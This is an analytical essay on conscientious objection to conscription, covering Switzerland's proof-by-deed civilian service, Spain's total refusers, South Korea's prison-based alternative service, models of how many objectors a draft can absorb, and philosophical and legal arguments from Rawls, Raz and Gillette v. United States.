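A government that cannot judge each objector's sincerity can drop the hearing and make alternative service longer or harder than military service, so that men with weak reasons stay in the army. Germany tried combining sincerity checks with longer alternative service in 1984, with little lasting effect on applications. Switzerland has relied on a longer term since 2009. Spain jailed men who refused both military and alternative service, and South Korea makes recognised objectors work in prisons for twice as long as a soldier serves.

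### What willingness to serve longer proves

The Swiss call their system *Tatbeweis*, or proof by deed. According to ZIVI (2007), the agency that runs Swiss civilian service, the system treats a man's willingness to do clearly longer civilian service as sufficient proof that military service conflicts with his conscience.

A Swiss conscript who has not started basic training must serve 243 days in the army or 365 in civilian service. Someone who chooses civilian service shows that he would rather give up another 122 days than serve in the army. This is better evidence than a well-written statement, because he has to work the days. Of the 4,705 men and women who left the civilian service rolls in 2024, 98.3 percent had completed every day, according to ZIVI's *Faktenblatt* (2026).

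The choice shows how strongly he prefers civilian service, but not why. A pacifist might make it, but so might someone who hates barracks life or a medical student who wants hospital experience. The extra days are also easier for a student with a free year than for a self-employed father, so the father may end up in the army even if his objection is stronger.

Making alternative service longer should still raise the proportion of sincere applicants, since people with weak reasons will usually drop out first. But a man who cannot in conscience serve in the military will accept almost any term, so the people the exemption was meant to protect serve all of the added time.

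### Switzerland drops the hearing

Until March 2009, a Swiss applicant explained his reasons in writing and then appeared before three members of an admissions commission. ZIVI acknowledged that the commission could judge only whether he described a conflict of conscience credibly, not the conscience itself. In 2006 the commission rejected only 94 applicants, about 6 percent of those whose reasons it assessed, at a cost of 59,146 francs per rejection. Members of parliament thought this was too little to justify a commission of 110 people.

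From April 2009, an applicant only had to declare a conflict of conscience and agree to the longer civilian service. That service had already been one and a half times as long as military service when hearings were required, so the reform removed the hearings without changing the length. This makes it possible to see whether the hearings or the longer service had been keeping people away.

The Swiss government expected at most 2,500 applications for civilian service a year. It received 8,589 in the first twelve months, compared with 1,946 in 2008. In *Auswirkungen der Tatbeweislösung beim Zivildienst* (2010), the Swiss cabinet (Bundesrat) concluded that it had been wrong to think the longer term of service deterred people more than the hearing did.

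The table shows how many people the state admitted each year. The figures up to 2012 come from ZIVI (2013).

| Year | Admissions | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1,441 | Hearings |
| 2007 | 1,463 | Hearings |
| 2008 | 1,632 | Last full year of hearings |
| 2009 | 6,720 | Hearings end in April |
| 2010 | 6,826 | First full year without hearings |
| 2011 | 4,670 | Stricter rules from February |
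| 2012 | 5,139 | |
| 2017 | 6,785 | |
| 2024 | 6,799 | |
| 2025 | 7,211 | Record |

Because the commission had rejected so few applicants, most of the new applicants must have been people who would not have applied under the old system. As under Germany's postcard law, some probably had a sincere objection but feared the hearing, and others had weaker reasons. ZIVI had warned before the reform that the hurdles were probably too high. The government accepts that some applicants today may have no conflict of conscience, but nobody knows how many.

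The timing of applications suggests that some were impulsive. Applications peaked in July and November 2009, just as new recruits began basic training. The authorities then made recruits serve four weeks before deciding their applications. Applications did not peak when the next recruits began in March 2010. The length of civilian service had not changed, so the short delay had deterred people who were not deterred by months of extra service.

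The army also lost fewer men than the admissions suggest. Recruit schools discharged 18.6 percent of their intake in 2009, up from an average of 16.3 percent over the previous four years. The rise was small because medical discharges fell as transfers to civilian service increased. Some recruits had probably been leaving on medical grounds to avoid the hearing.

### The vote of June 2026

Admissions fell by almost a third in 2011, after the government tightened the rules for civilian service. But the government had expected some decline anyway, because about half of the first year's applicants were soldiers who had already finished basic training, and that backlog was bound to shrink. By 2017 admissions had almost returned to their 2010 level.

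The government proposed eight further restrictions in 2019, but the lower house of parliament rejected the bill in June 2020. Parliament later asked for six of them again. In the Bundesrat's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Zivildienstgesetzes* (2025), the government complained that civilian service had become a mass phenomenon, although under the constitution it was supposed to be an exception. About a third of those admitted had already completed basic training.

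The existing rule was generous to these late applicants because it multiplied only the days they still owed. Someone who had served all his training days owed 1.5 times zero, and could leave the army without doing any civilian service. The new law requires at least 150 days from anyone who transfers after basic training, and no longer admits people who have no days left unless the army calls them up for active duty. ZIVI gives these examples:

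| Time of transfer | Army days left | Civilian days, old rule | Civilian days, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before basic training | 243 | 365 | 365 |
| After the second refresher course | 81 | 122 | 150 |
| After the fourth refresher course | 43 | 65 | 150 |

Officers and senior sergeants will now have to do 50 percent more days of civilian service than they had left in the army, up from 10 percent. Doctors and medical students can no longer use civilian service to work in their own field. The remaining measures make objectors start sooner and serve every year.

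The Young Greens and Civiva, an association that supports civilian service, forced a referendum on the law. On 14 June 2026, 52.5 percent of voters approved it, with majorities in 20 of the 26 cantons (Swissinfo's *Schweizer Stimmende sagen mit 52,5 Prozent Ja zum Zivildienstgesetz*). Supporters argued that civilian service had become a comfortable alternative and was taking too many people from the army. The political scientist Urs Bieri told Swiss radio that the campaign had attracted little attention and that voters who are unsure what a proposal involves tend to vote yes (SRF's *Der Wechsel vom Militär in den Zivildienst wird erschwert*). The result is therefore weak evidence of what burden on objectors the Swiss consider fair.

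The lower house has also asked the government to report on bringing back the hearing. The government said in 2022 that it doubted a hearing would do much for the army's numbers, but admissions quadrupled in 2009 after the hearings ended, which is evidence against that view. Still, a new hearing might deter fewer people than the old one did, because civilian service is now familiar and applicants could learn from one another how to prepare.

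### Spain's total refusers

Spain's 1978 constitution recognised conscientious objection, and a 1984 law created a substitute social service. The state approved nearly every written application, so Spain had no real conscience test. From 1991, military service lasted nine months and social service thirteen.

Applications rose from under 30,000 in 1991 to more than 120,000 in 1997. But a movement of *insumisos* ("the insubordinate") refused both military and civilian service, arguing that accepting a substitute meant accepting the state's right to conscript. The first group of 57 publicly declared their refusal in February 1989. Many of those who followed could easily have gained legal recognition as objectors, but they chose a trial over thirteen months of civilian work.

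In the early 1990s, the standard sentence was two years, four months and a day. The trials gave the movement publicity, and some judges acquitted defendants or imposed lighter sentences. In 1993 the government began letting imprisoned refusers out during the day, but some broke the conditions so that they would go back to a closed prison. The penal code of 1995 largely replaced prison with fines and long bans on public employment for men who refused social service. In 1998 parliament abolished the remaining prison terms for ordinary draft refusal.

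Punishment did not stop the movement. By the usual estimates, about 20,000 men refused both services and a little over 1,600 went to prison. If so, fewer than one in ten served time, and the risk for each man fell as more men joined. The trials probably helped spread refusal in places such as the Basque Country and Navarre, where the refusers had many sympathisers.

The threat of prison seems to have kept most objectors within the law. Legal objectors greatly outnumbered the insumisos, and many of them might have refused social service too if there had been no penalty. But the army still lost a conscript each time someone objected legally. Spain's conservative government agreed in 1996 to move to a professional army, and the last conscripts went home at the end of 2001. Mass objection made that decision easier, but the government also wanted a smaller, more modern force.

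### South Korea's alternative service in prisons

South Korea used to jail everyone who refused the draft. Most were Jehovah's Witnesses, and in the years before 2018 roughly 500 or 600 men a year went to prison. Refusal continued despite the punishment, but it did not spread far beyond this small religious group.

In June 2018 South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled that the conscription law violated freedom of conscience because it offered no alternative service. The court gave parliament until the end of 2019 to create one, but upheld the clause that punishes men who refuse the draft without a valid reason. Under the resulting law, objectors live and work in correctional facilities for 36 months, compared with 18 months of service for soldiers in the army.

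About 2,000 men applied in 2020, including many who had been waiting for a legal alternative. Since then only a few hundred have applied each year, while the armed forces take in around 200,000 men. Objectors therefore number well under one per 100 conscripts, and their annual total is not far from the number who used to go to prison each year.

South Korea's low numbers do not show how well a 36-month term would deter objectors on its own, because the country also kept a conscience test. A committee examines each applicant's beliefs and history before admitting him, and Switzerland's experience suggests that a hearing can deter more people than a longer term.

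The terms of alternative service have also excluded at least one man whose sincerity is hard to doubt. Kim Min-hyung, a 28-year-old peace activist, failed to report for military service on 23 February 2026 and also refused the alternative, which is prison work. Only 12 men had done this before him, all Jehovah's Witnesses, according to The Korea Herald's *Choosing jail over enlistment. One Korean man's pacifist stand*. Kim calls the prison work a substitute punishment. Valdés reports in *Un pacifista desafía la mili en Corea del Sur y su alternativa* that Kim said he would be open to serving in social welfare or public safety.

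Kim faces up to 18 months in prison, half the length of the service he refused. If men cared only about time, many more would choose prison, so the criminal record and the shame must matter a lot to them. South Korean law generally moves anyone sentenced to at least 18 months into a reserve category that the army calls up only for wartime labour, as Pyo (2026) explains in *US prison term counts toward Korean military exemption, court rules*. But according to Valdés, a change that took effect in 2025 lets the state call men up again after they have served a sentence for refusing, which makes choosing prison riskier.

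### Why similar prices had different effects

Spain and Switzerland each required objectors to serve roughly four extra months. Austria, which had also dropped its hearings, required three, with nine months of civilian service compared with six in the army. ZIVI reported in 2007 that about 24 percent of Austrians fit for service did civilian service. By 2017 the share was 45 percent, according to a speech in the Austrian Parliament, although the length of both kinds of service had not changed. The number of people willing to serve a given number of extra months evidently depends on much else.

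South Korea differs from the other three in the threat it faces. It is still technically at war with the North, and Kim grew up within earshot of live-fire exercises near the border. Spain's draft became unpopular as the Cold War was ending, when few Spaniards feared an invasion. A South Korean man who refuses to serve is more likely than a Spanish objector was to meet people who think he is leaving them undefended.

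Public opinion also affects how much a prison sentence harms a man. Some Spanish refusers came home to supportive neighbours and local politicians, while a Korean with a conviction for refusing could expect trouble finding a job. Swiss objectors face few social consequences. They worked almost 1.9 million days in 2025, about half of those days in social services, and many people therefore know them as useful helpers.

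Finally, the army's need for soldiers influences how hard governments make it to object. South Korea has a shrinking population and a shortage of recruits. The head of its conscription agency has called for an overhaul of the whole system, according to The Korea Times' *'Fundamental' overhaul of military service system vital for nat'l security* (2026). In 2010, the Swiss army had more soldiers than it needed, and the government thought the rise in objection would not endanger the army's numbers for four or five years. The government pressed for tougher rules later, when it expected a shortage.

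A Swiss draft of 2007 explicitly tied the length of civilian service to the army's need for soldiers. Under a proposed clause of the *Zivildienstgesetz*, the civilian service law, parliament could have raised the length from 1.5 to 1.8 times that of military service if growing numbers of objectors left the army short for two years running. It could also have lowered it to 1.2 times if the army had men to spare. The clause makes sense as a way to manage recruitment, but it undermines the claim that the extra days measure sincerity, because a man's conscience does not become harder to prove when the army is short of soldiers.

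Making objection harder can also lead people to avoid service in other ways. Opponents of the new Swiss law warned that it would encourage more men to seek a medical discharge and do neither military nor civilian service. In South Korea, some men stay abroad to avoid the draft. The authorities recorded 929 violations of the travel rules between 2021 and 2025 and suspended proceedings in 794 of them, according to Yi (2026), in *8 in 10 draft dodgers violating travel rules go unpunished*. These numbers are small for a country that drafts so many men, and there is no evidence that the harsh alternative service caused the violations.

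### When does a longer term become a punishment?

The human-rights objection is that a state cannot recognise a right of conscience and then penalise people for using it. The UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the main treaty on civil and political rights, has not ruled out making alternative service longer than military service. In *Järvinen v. Finland* (1990), it accepted 16 months of alternative service when army service was 8 months, after Finland had stopped examining objectors' beliefs. But in *Foin v. France* (1999), it found that a term twice as long as military service was discriminatory. France had argued that doubling the term was the only way to test sincerity, but the Committee did not accept this as a reasonable and objective ground.

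Governments usually give a second justification, that the extra months make up for the heavier burden on soldiers, which can include confinement to barracks and greater danger. Supporters of Germany's longer term made this argument. A legal opinion for the Swiss government concluded that civilian service between 1.3 and 2 times as long as military service should be acceptable, because a term much below that range would amount to a free choice and one much above it would look like a penalty.

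The new Swiss minimum is harder to judge by this standard. A soldier with 43 days left will owe 150, or about 3.5 times as many, which supports critics who call the rule punitive. But he has already served 200 days, so his total of 350 is about 1.4 times the normal military term, and less than the 365 days owed by someone who objected from the start. The government argues that the rule makes the total burden fairer and that people with a genuine conflict can still leave. The total is the better measure of fairness between citizens, but a soldier who comes to object late gets no reduction in the minimum for the days he has already served.

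South Korea's term is at the top of the Swiss range even before counting the conditions. In May 2024 the country's Constitutional Court upheld the system by five votes to four, with the majority comparing the objectors' burden to the hardship and danger of military service. Soldiers do face more danger, but Korean objectors also live where they work, so the usual argument that soldiers lose their evenings and are confined to barracks cannot justify the extra 18 months.

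## How many objectors can a draft absorb?

The Swiss government tightened its rules because it expected a shortage of soldiers. Mass objection can also break a draft by producing more claims than the authorities can decide, or by making the men who have not objected unwilling to serve. A country can reach one of these limits while still far from the others.

### Running short of soldiers

Suppose that F fit men are available in a given year, that the army needs R of them, and that a share q object. That leaves F(1 − q) men. The army can fill its ranks as long as this number is at least R, or in other words as long as

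q ≤ 1 − R/F.

The share of men who can object without leaving the army short depends heavily on how many it needs. If, for example, F is 300,000 and the army needs 120,000 men, up to 60 percent can object. If it needs 240,000, the limit is 20 percent. If 30 percent object, 210,000 men remain, which is 90,000 more than the smaller army needs but 30,000 fewer than the larger one needs.

The formula is a simplification. Other exemptions, such as those for fathers or police officers, use up the same margin as objectors do. An army that loses mainly its better-educated recruits, as the Bundeswehr did in the 1970s, may run short of particular skills before it runs short of men.

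F also depends partly on policy, because the state decides who counts as fit. West German doctors found only 9 percent of the men born in 1965 permanently unfit at their first examination. In 2009 the figure was 41 percent, partly because the state had abolished the lowest grade of fitness in 2004. A government that needs more soldiers can relax its medical standards again.

R can change much faster. The United States inducted 3.3 million men in 1943 and 49,514 in 1972, according to the Selective Service System. An objection rate that an army hardly notices in peacetime could therefore be disastrous in a major war.

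### Did either army run short?

Objectors did not leave the American army short of men in 1972. The Gates Commission had counted about 1.5 million eligible nineteen-year-olds. Inductions in 1972 equaled 3 percent of that number, and the roughly 65,000 objector exemptions equaled 4 percent. Even if another half a million men had volunteered, close to 900,000 would have remained. *A Weapon Against War* (Levi and DeTray 1992), a study of objection in the United States, Australia and France, suggests that this surplus made the government more tolerant, because it needed only a small proportion of potential draftees and found it easier to exempt dissenters than to deal with them as troublemakers.

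West Germany had less room for objectors. In the 1970s the government told the Bundestag, the federal parliament, that it expected to call up about 76.5 percent of fit men born in 1954. The remaining 23.5 percent had to include volunteers, police officers and civil defence workers as well as objectors. This helps explain why military planners thought an objection rate of 10 percent would be dangerous.

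The margin later grew, as the table shows. The figures for men born in 1965 and 1986 come from government answers to parliamentary questions, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wehrgerechtigkeit* (1994) and *Umsetzung der Wehrpflicht im Jahr 2009* (2010) respectively. The middle row uses a Cologne court's estimates, as described in the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *BVerwG 6 C 9.04* (2005), a judgment of Germany's highest administrative court. The percentages are calculated from these figures.

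| Men | Fit men (F) | Soldiers (R) | Limit on objection | Share who objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western men born in 1965 | 403,499 | up to 301,518 | at least 25% | about 13% |
| Men available in 2004 | 340,000–360,000 | 80,000 | 76–78% | 39–41% |
| Men born in 1986 | 237,093 | 67,509 | 72% | at most 58% |

These are rough comparisons. The number of soldiers born in 1965 includes any who came from the East, so the western limit may have been higher than 25 percent. The 58 percent for men born in 1986 includes everyone not counted in the other categories, some of whom were volunteers or police officers. The defence ministry also thought the Cologne court had counted too many available men and too few objectors. But the ministry itself expected to have 120,000 available men in each age group and to need only 58,000.

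By 2003, recognised objectors almost certainly outnumbered new conscripts, though the army still had more men available than it needed. The Cologne court put recognised objectors at about 140,000 a year from 2000 to 2004, and the ministry thought that figure was too low. In 2003, 102,600 conscripts began military service.

According to Kuhlmann and Lippert, the ministry's plan for an army of 370,000 assumed that 11.7 percent of men liable to serve would object each year until 2000. By the Cologne court's figures, the share a few years later was about 32 percent, nearly three times what the plan assumed. The army's need for conscripts had fallen sharply by then. If the army had stayed the same size, so many objections might have caused a shortage.

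The German government does not seem to have reduced the army because it expected too few men to serve. If it had, objectors would have caused a shortage that never appeared in the figures. But a government worried about a shortage would not excuse more men than the law required. In 2003 the defence ministry stopped calling up most men over 23, married men without children, and men in the lower fitness grade. It also excused men who had signed a training contract. Of the fit men born in 1986 who had not objected, 29,489 passed the age limit without a call-up. The army could have taken them if objectors had left it short.

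### Claims that arrive faster than decisions

A conscience test creates a separate limit, because officials can decide only so many cases a year, and the draft may reach this limit even when the army has plenty of recruits. If *a* claims arrive each year and officials decide *d* of them, the backlog grows by *a* − *d*. Suppose 40,000 claims arrive each year and officials decide 30,000. After three years, 30,000 cases are waiting and a new applicant can expect to wait a year. After six years, the expected wait is two years.

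The delay also encourages men with weak claims to apply, though they would gain little from a quick decision. If officials take two years to decide and the army leaves an applicant alone in the meantime, he puts off service by two years even if he loses. A longer queue therefore gives more men a reason to apply, and their claims lengthen it further.

West Germany reached this limit in the 1970s. At the end of 1983, 101,000 applications were waiting. Even if nobody new had applied and officials had decided 60,000 cases a year, about as many as were then arriving, clearing them would have taken 20 months. By 1971, Americans were also filing appeals faster than Selective Service could process them.

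A government can speed up decisions by examining each claim less thoroughly. In 1967 Congress dropped the requirement for an outside investigation when an American objector appealed. This saved time but, according to Levi and DeTray, left appeal boards with less information. Germany went further in 1984 with a written procedure that eliminated the queue but also most of the test.

Australia avoided much of the work by holding hearings later in the process. A young man could declare his objection when he registered, but a court heard his case only if a ballot selected him and he then passed a medical examination. American draft boards judged claims from many men whom the army would never call. Australian courts decided only 1,012 cases between 1965 and August 1971. But the system was harder on applicants. The Australian Council of Churches complained that they could face a medical examination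 or a call-up while their cases were pending.

### When willing men stop complying

The political scientist Margaret Levi argues that each man's decision depends partly on other people's, which the calculation so far has ignored. Her theory of contingent consent, set out in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), draws on two centuries of military service in six democracies. Under this theory, citizens are more likely to comply when they think the government makes and carries out its decisions fairly, and when they believe other citizens are doing their share. Coercion still matters, but a democracy also depends on people who serve partly because they accept that they should.

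This means refusal may spread. Levi writes in *The Contingencies of Consent* (1997), a chapter of the same book, that citizens who would otherwise comply become less willing when they discover that others are not contributing. Suppose that 10 percent of men object whatever anyone else does, and that every 100 objectors prompt another 50 men to object, who prompt another 25, and so on. In total, 20 percent of men object. If every 100 objectors prompt 80 more, 50 percent do. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a draft that could easily spare its original objectors might still fail.

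Objectors need not have this effect. A man who spends his term working in a hospital is visibly contributing, so he gives others much less reason to feel cheated than a man who avoids all service by waiting in a queue. Of the 52,042 recognised German objectors born in 1965, 38,264 completed their full alternative service, and about 3,900 more served in other ways, including some who did full military service.

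### The United States, Australia and France

Levi and Stephen DeTray applied this theory to objectors. They distinguished absolutists, who refuse whatever the consequences; opportunists, who only want to avoid service; and contingent dissenters, who disapprove of the war or think the draft unfair but object only if the consequences are bearable. They therefore expected objection to rise when a war lost legitimacy or the law made objecting easier.

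Objection rates in the three countries differed as predicted. Slightly more than 0.4 percent of American registrants claimed objector status during the Vietnam War, compared with slightly more than 0.1 percent of Australian registrants. In France, no more than 500 men objected between 1950 and 1962, a period that included the Algerian War. These objectors were less than 0.02 percent of the men called up, and about four-fifths of them were Jehovah's Witnesses. Until French law recognised objectors in 1963, they went to prison and could be imprisoned again if they still refused after their release.

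But the comparison cannot show which cause mattered most. In the comparison, objecting was hardest in France, which also had the least opposition to the war and the widest acceptance of conscription. The United States was at the other end on all three, with Australia in between. Religion and traditions of individual rights may also have played a part. The best evidence on the effect of difficulty comes from France after the war, where applications jumped when a 1983 law made objector status easier to obtain. France was at peace, so an unpopular war cannot explain the increase.

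Their evidence from the world wars is weaker than they suggest. They argue that objection grew in the Second World War, even though that war was more popular, because the authorities treated objectors less harshly. But by their own figures, claims fell from 0.27 percent of American registrants in the first war to 0.21 percent in the second. The number who held to their claims did grow, from about 4,000 to about 43,000. That still fits their theory, since abuse in the army camps had made most First World War objectors give up.

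The Korean War is a better test of legitimacy, because objectors faced about the same burdens as in the Second World War. In 1952 there were 1.64 objectors per 100 inductions, about four times the Second World War rate, counting everyone the boards recognised in that war. An unpopular war had therefore raised the rate of objection more than a decade before *Seeger*, which makes it harder to attribute the whole increase by 1966 to the courts.

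In Australia, Levi and DeTray found an almost perfect inverse relation between claims and rejections, which suggests that tolerant courts attracted applicants. In absolute numbers, this relation holds only from 1967. Claims decided by the courts rose from 99 in 1965 to 135 in 1967, even though the refusal rate rose from 11 to 27 percent. Refusals declined only after that, while claims kept growing. Refusal rates also varied by state. Courts refused 21 percent of claims in New South Wales, where a single magistrate with strict views had decided all the cases, and 7 percent in Victoria.

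Counts of objector claims also leave out most of the people who withdraw their consent. According to official figures, 53,315 young Australians failed to register between 1965 and 1972, nearly 50 times the number who had their objector claims heard. In France, by some accounts, 3,000 to 4,000 men deserted or fled to Switzerland during the Algerian War. Some of these men were probably opportunists, but a government that counted only its objectors would have badly underestimated the reluctance to serve.

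Of the three countries, the United States came closest to losing the consent its draft depended on. Protesters had returned 25,000 draft cards by November 1970, and sympathetic juries increasingly tolerated even the destruction of draft records. Levi and DeTray suggest that draft board members, too, grew more lenient as opposition to the war spread. Losing the support of the people who run it can weaken a draft even when there are plenty of eligible men.

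### Equity of service and the surplus of men

Germany's principle of equity of service is awkward for a small army. An army that needs few men can spare many objectors, but it also leaves many other men at home, and those it calls up may reasonably ask why they have to go.

In the Cologne case, a student born in 1982 made that complaint when he challenged his call-up for nine months of service from January 2004. The court cancelled the call-up in April 2004 because it calculated that the army was calling up only about one in three of the men available, even after excluding objectors. In January 2005 the Bundesverwaltungsgericht overturned this ruling and sent the case back. It agreed that the ministry had acted unlawfully when it excused married men and others without a basis in statute, but held that a conscript could not demand to be excused merely because the state had wrongly excused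 someone else.

Whether the call-up was fair depended on which men were counted. Only 15 percent of men born in 1986 did military service as conscripts, which opposition members of parliament called extreme injustice. The government replied that the 2005 judgment required it to count only men available to the army, which excluded the unfit, the legally exempt and recognised objectors. On that count, 67,509 men served as conscripts and 29,489 were never called, so about 70 percent served. Both figures are correct, but a conscript is more likely to notice the 15 percent, because he sees most of his former classmates at home.

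Under the legal measure, mass objection makes a small draft look fairer because objectors don't count as available. If the army needs 120,000 men and 300,000 are fit, it calls up 40 percent of those available when nobody objects. If 30 percent object, it calls up 57 percent of the rest, and if 60 percent object, it calls up all of them. Stricter medical standards and wider legal exemptions have the same effect, even though they leave more men doing no service at all.

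Little evidence suggests that the uneven call-up drove more Germans to object. Objections fell from about 140,000 a year in the early 2000s to 87,590 in 2010, although the two figures may count different stages of the process. Men had less reason to apply as the chance of a call-up fell, so the decline does not show that they thought the system was fair. But the decline suggests that unfairness weakened German conscription mainly through politics and the courts, not through more men refusing to serve.

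The same problem would return with a new German draft. Richter (2024) notes that too wide a gap between the men available and the men called up can violate equity of service. A legal opinion published by Greenpeace argues that choosing conscripts by lot would be arbitrary and therefore unconstitutional. Its argument would apply even if nobody objected, because the army would still need only some of the men liable for service.

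## Does a claim of conscience weaken when many people make it?

A state that runs short of conscripts, or of officials to judge claims, has a practical reason to turn objectors away. Whether that would be right depends on why the state exempts them. If exemption is a favour, the state can withdraw it when it becomes too great a burden. If people have a right not to be made to kill, it is hard to see why that right should shrink because others have it too. Widespread refusal may also be a sign that the war is wrong.

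### Exemption as a favour

American officials have usually treated the exemption as a favour. The Senate committee's report on the 1948 draft law called it a "privilege", as Raley notes. In *United States v. Macintosh* (1931), the Supreme Court denied citizenship to a man who would fight only in wars he considered morally justified. It held that objectors were exempt from service only because Congress had chosen to excuse them.

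The best-known argument for this view comes from *Reynolds v. United States* (1878), a polygamy case. A Mormon in Utah said his religion required him to take more than one wife and that he faced damnation if he refused. The Court answered that Congress could not control opinions but could forbid harmful actions. It said that excusing him because of his beliefs would "permit every citizen to become a law unto himself".

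The Court also worried that objection would spread. In *United States v. Schwimmer* (1929), it denied citizenship to a 49-year-old pacifist. As a woman of that age, she would never have been drafted, but the Court feared she would make other citizens less willing to fight. It abandoned both citizenship rulings in 1946.

The argument in *Reynolds* is too broad, because it would also rule out exemptions for pacifists. Every pacifist who wins an exemption has put his own judgment above a general law, and as Haile points out, the United States could still raise an army. A draft also differs from a ban on polygamy because it orders people to act. Harlan Stone, a future chief justice who heard objectors' appeals during the First World War, thought that forcing a man to do what he thinks wrong violates his conscience, while stopping him from doing what he thinks right seldom does. The Mormon defendant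 would have disagreed, since he believed he had a duty to marry again, but few commands are as grave as an order to kill.

If most objectors were like the colonial Quakers, who would not fight even when punished, the state might also gain few soldiers by withdrawing their exemption, however many objectors there were.

### Exemption as a right

Article 4(3) of Germany's Basic Law makes refusal a right, with no exception for a shortage of soldiers. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defends a similar right in *The Authority of Law* (1979), arguing that a liberal state should respect people's autonomy and so should not force them to act against their deepest moral convictions, even mistaken ones. Other interests can outweigh this right. Raz would prefer governments to avoid laws that many people will conscientiously oppose, because exemptions invite false claims and make officials pry into private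 beliefs.

On this view, each person's claim has the same weight however many others make it, but the state's reason for refusing it can get stronger as more people object. Suppose again that an army needs 120,000 of 300,000 fit men. It can excuse 180,000 objectors and still fill every post, but excusing one more would leave a post empty. The state therefore has a better reason to refuse that man than the first, even though their claims are equally strong.

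Refusing only the men who happened to apply last would be arbitrary. The state would have to turn everyone away, find a fair way to choose, or manage with fewer soldiers. Stone thought only the state's self-preservation could justify violating a person's conscience. By that standard, a government short of men for a limited war abroad should first raise soldiers' pay or reduce what it asks of the army.

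Large numbers can strengthen the case against a law. If it is wrong to force one person to act against his conscience, a law that would do this to 100,000 people is worse than one that would do it to ten.

### Rawls on refusing an unjust war

The American philosopher John Rawls (1999) distinguishes conscientious refusal from civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. He defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent breach of the law that appeals to the majority's sense of justice and is meant to change a law or policy. Someone who conscientiously refuses declines to obey, but he need not be trying to convince anyone, and his reasons may be personal, as course notes from the University of Hong Kong explain. A Quaker who quietly tells his draft board that he will not serve is refusing, while a man who burns his draft card at a rally is engaged in civil disobedience.

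Rawls supported selective objection. He imagined representatives of different nations agreeing on rules for war without knowing how powerful their own countries were. He thought they would allow war only for just causes such as self-defence, and would limit how armies could fight. On his view, a citizen may refuse to take part in a war that he believes breaks these rules. Rawls also thought that only the defence of liberty could justify conscription, because conscription restricts liberty so seriously.

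Rawls preferred selective objection to pacifism. A government can easily exempt pacifists, who oppose every war and so don't single out the current one. Selective objectors directly challenge its decision to fight a particular war. Rawls accepted that if enough people refused, a government might be unable to continue an unjust war.

Rawls did see a problem with numbers in the case of civil disobedience. In *The Justification of Civil Disobedience*, a section of the same book, he considers several minorities that have suffered the same injustice for the same length of time and have all failed to end it through normal politics. If one of them may break the law, so may the others, but if they all did so at once, the disorder might damage the just constitution they depend on. Rawls thought this unlikely, but concluded that such groups might have a duty to hold back. He suggested that they form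 an alliance to limit the overall level of dissent.

This solution does not work for people who refuse to kill. A group can put off a sit-in until next year, but a man who thinks a war is murder cannot fight in it this year and object the next. Rawls also intended his theory only for "a nearly just society" with a democratic government (*John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an excerpt from the book), so it does not justify asking dissenters in a dictatorship for the same restraint.

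### "What if everyone did that?"

People often answer an objector by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Philosophers call this the generalisation argument:

1. If everyone refused to fight, the country would be defenceless, which would be disastrous.
2. If it would be disastrous for everyone to do something, nobody may do it.
3. Therefore nobody may refuse to fight.

The second premise is false as it stands. If everyone became a doctor, nobody would grow food, but people may still become doctors. There is no danger of everyone doing so, and there is usually no danger of everyone refusing to fight either. The objector could also describe his act more precisely, as refusing because his conscience forbids him to fight. The effect of everyone in his position refusing would then depend on how many such people there are, and most drafts have had few.

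A better version of the argument appeals to fairness. One tax evader does no noticeable harm, but only because other people pay. An objector who wants an army to protect him but leaves the fighting to others seems to be in the same position. This complaint has some force against the young Germans of 1992 who thought their army should defend other NATO countries but would not take part themselves. It has much less force against a pacifist who wishes nobody would fight, or a selective objector who hopes everyone will refuse the same war, because neither is making an exception of himself. Alternative service reduces the unfairness, though the man called up in an objector's place may face much greater danger.

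The other reply is that if everyone refused, the policy might deserve to fail. Malament (1972), in *Selective Conscientious Objection and the Gillette Decision*, argues that if conscientious opposition left an army unable to fill even a small quota, it would be doubtful whether the government should be fighting the war or using conscripts in it. He adds that in a real emergency most people would see the danger and volunteer. This is too optimistic, because people can agree that a war is necessary while each hopes that someone else will fight it. Britain chose to conscript in 1939 rather than rely on volunteers. But Malament's main point is about men who think a war is wrong, not those who merely hope to avoid it.

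### What mass refusal says about a war

Mass refusal is evidence against a war only if people are more likely to refuse unjust wars than just ones. Suppose someone thinks a war is equally likely to be just or unjust, and that mass refusal is three times as likely if the war is unjust. Seeing mass refusal should raise his estimate of the probability that the war is unjust from 50 to 75 percent. But if people refuse mainly because they are afraid of dying, mass refusal is about as likely in either case, and seeing it should barely change his estimate.

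Britain's experience in the Second World War suggests that fear is not the main reason men claim to be objectors. The National Service Act of 1939 allowed men to object to that particular war and did not require religious reasons. Yet the share of men who claimed to be objectors fell as the danger grew. According to Malament, it was 1.8 percent in the prewar registration, below 0.6 percent after June 1940, when France had fallen and Britain faced invasion, and below 0.5 percent after February 1941. Growing hostility towards objectors may have contributed, but many men had probably also become convinced that the war was necessary.

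The absence of refusal is much weaker evidence that a war is just. Hardly any Frenchmen objected during the Algerian War, but objectors went to prison, so we can infer little from their silence about whether France was right to fight. Treating refusal as evidence also does not help someone who is right when almost everyone else is wrong, because he needs a right to refuse that does not depend on how many people agree with him.

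### Gillette v. United States

Guy Gillette refused induction because he thought the Vietnam War was unjust, though he was willing to fight in defence of the United States or in a United Nations peacekeeping war. Louis Negre, a devout Catholic already in the army, sought a discharge because he believed his faith required him to tell just wars from unjust ones and to take no part in the latter. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against both, by eight votes to one, although it did not doubt that Gillette was sincere.

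Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote the Court's opinion, conceded that the usual reasons for exempting objectors, such as respect for conscience and the futility of making them fight, applied to selective objectors too, and that Congress could reasonably have exempted them. But he concluded that the Constitution did not require an exemption, because the law did not discriminate among religions on its face, as an encyclopedia article from Middle Tennessee State University explains, and Congress had good nonreligious reasons for excluding selective objectors.

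Marshall's main reason was fairness. A man might oppose a particular war because of its aims, its weapons or his country's allies, and draft boards would have to decide whether his objection came from conscience or politics. Marshall expected "erratic or even discriminatory" decisions. A man's view of a war might also change with events. The government warned that educated and well-advised applicants would do best. The Court also mentioned the army's need for men and the risk of weakening the resolve of soldiers who served despite doubts, a concern close to Levi's idea of contingent consent. It also thought Congress could protect democratic decisions from people who refused to comply with them.

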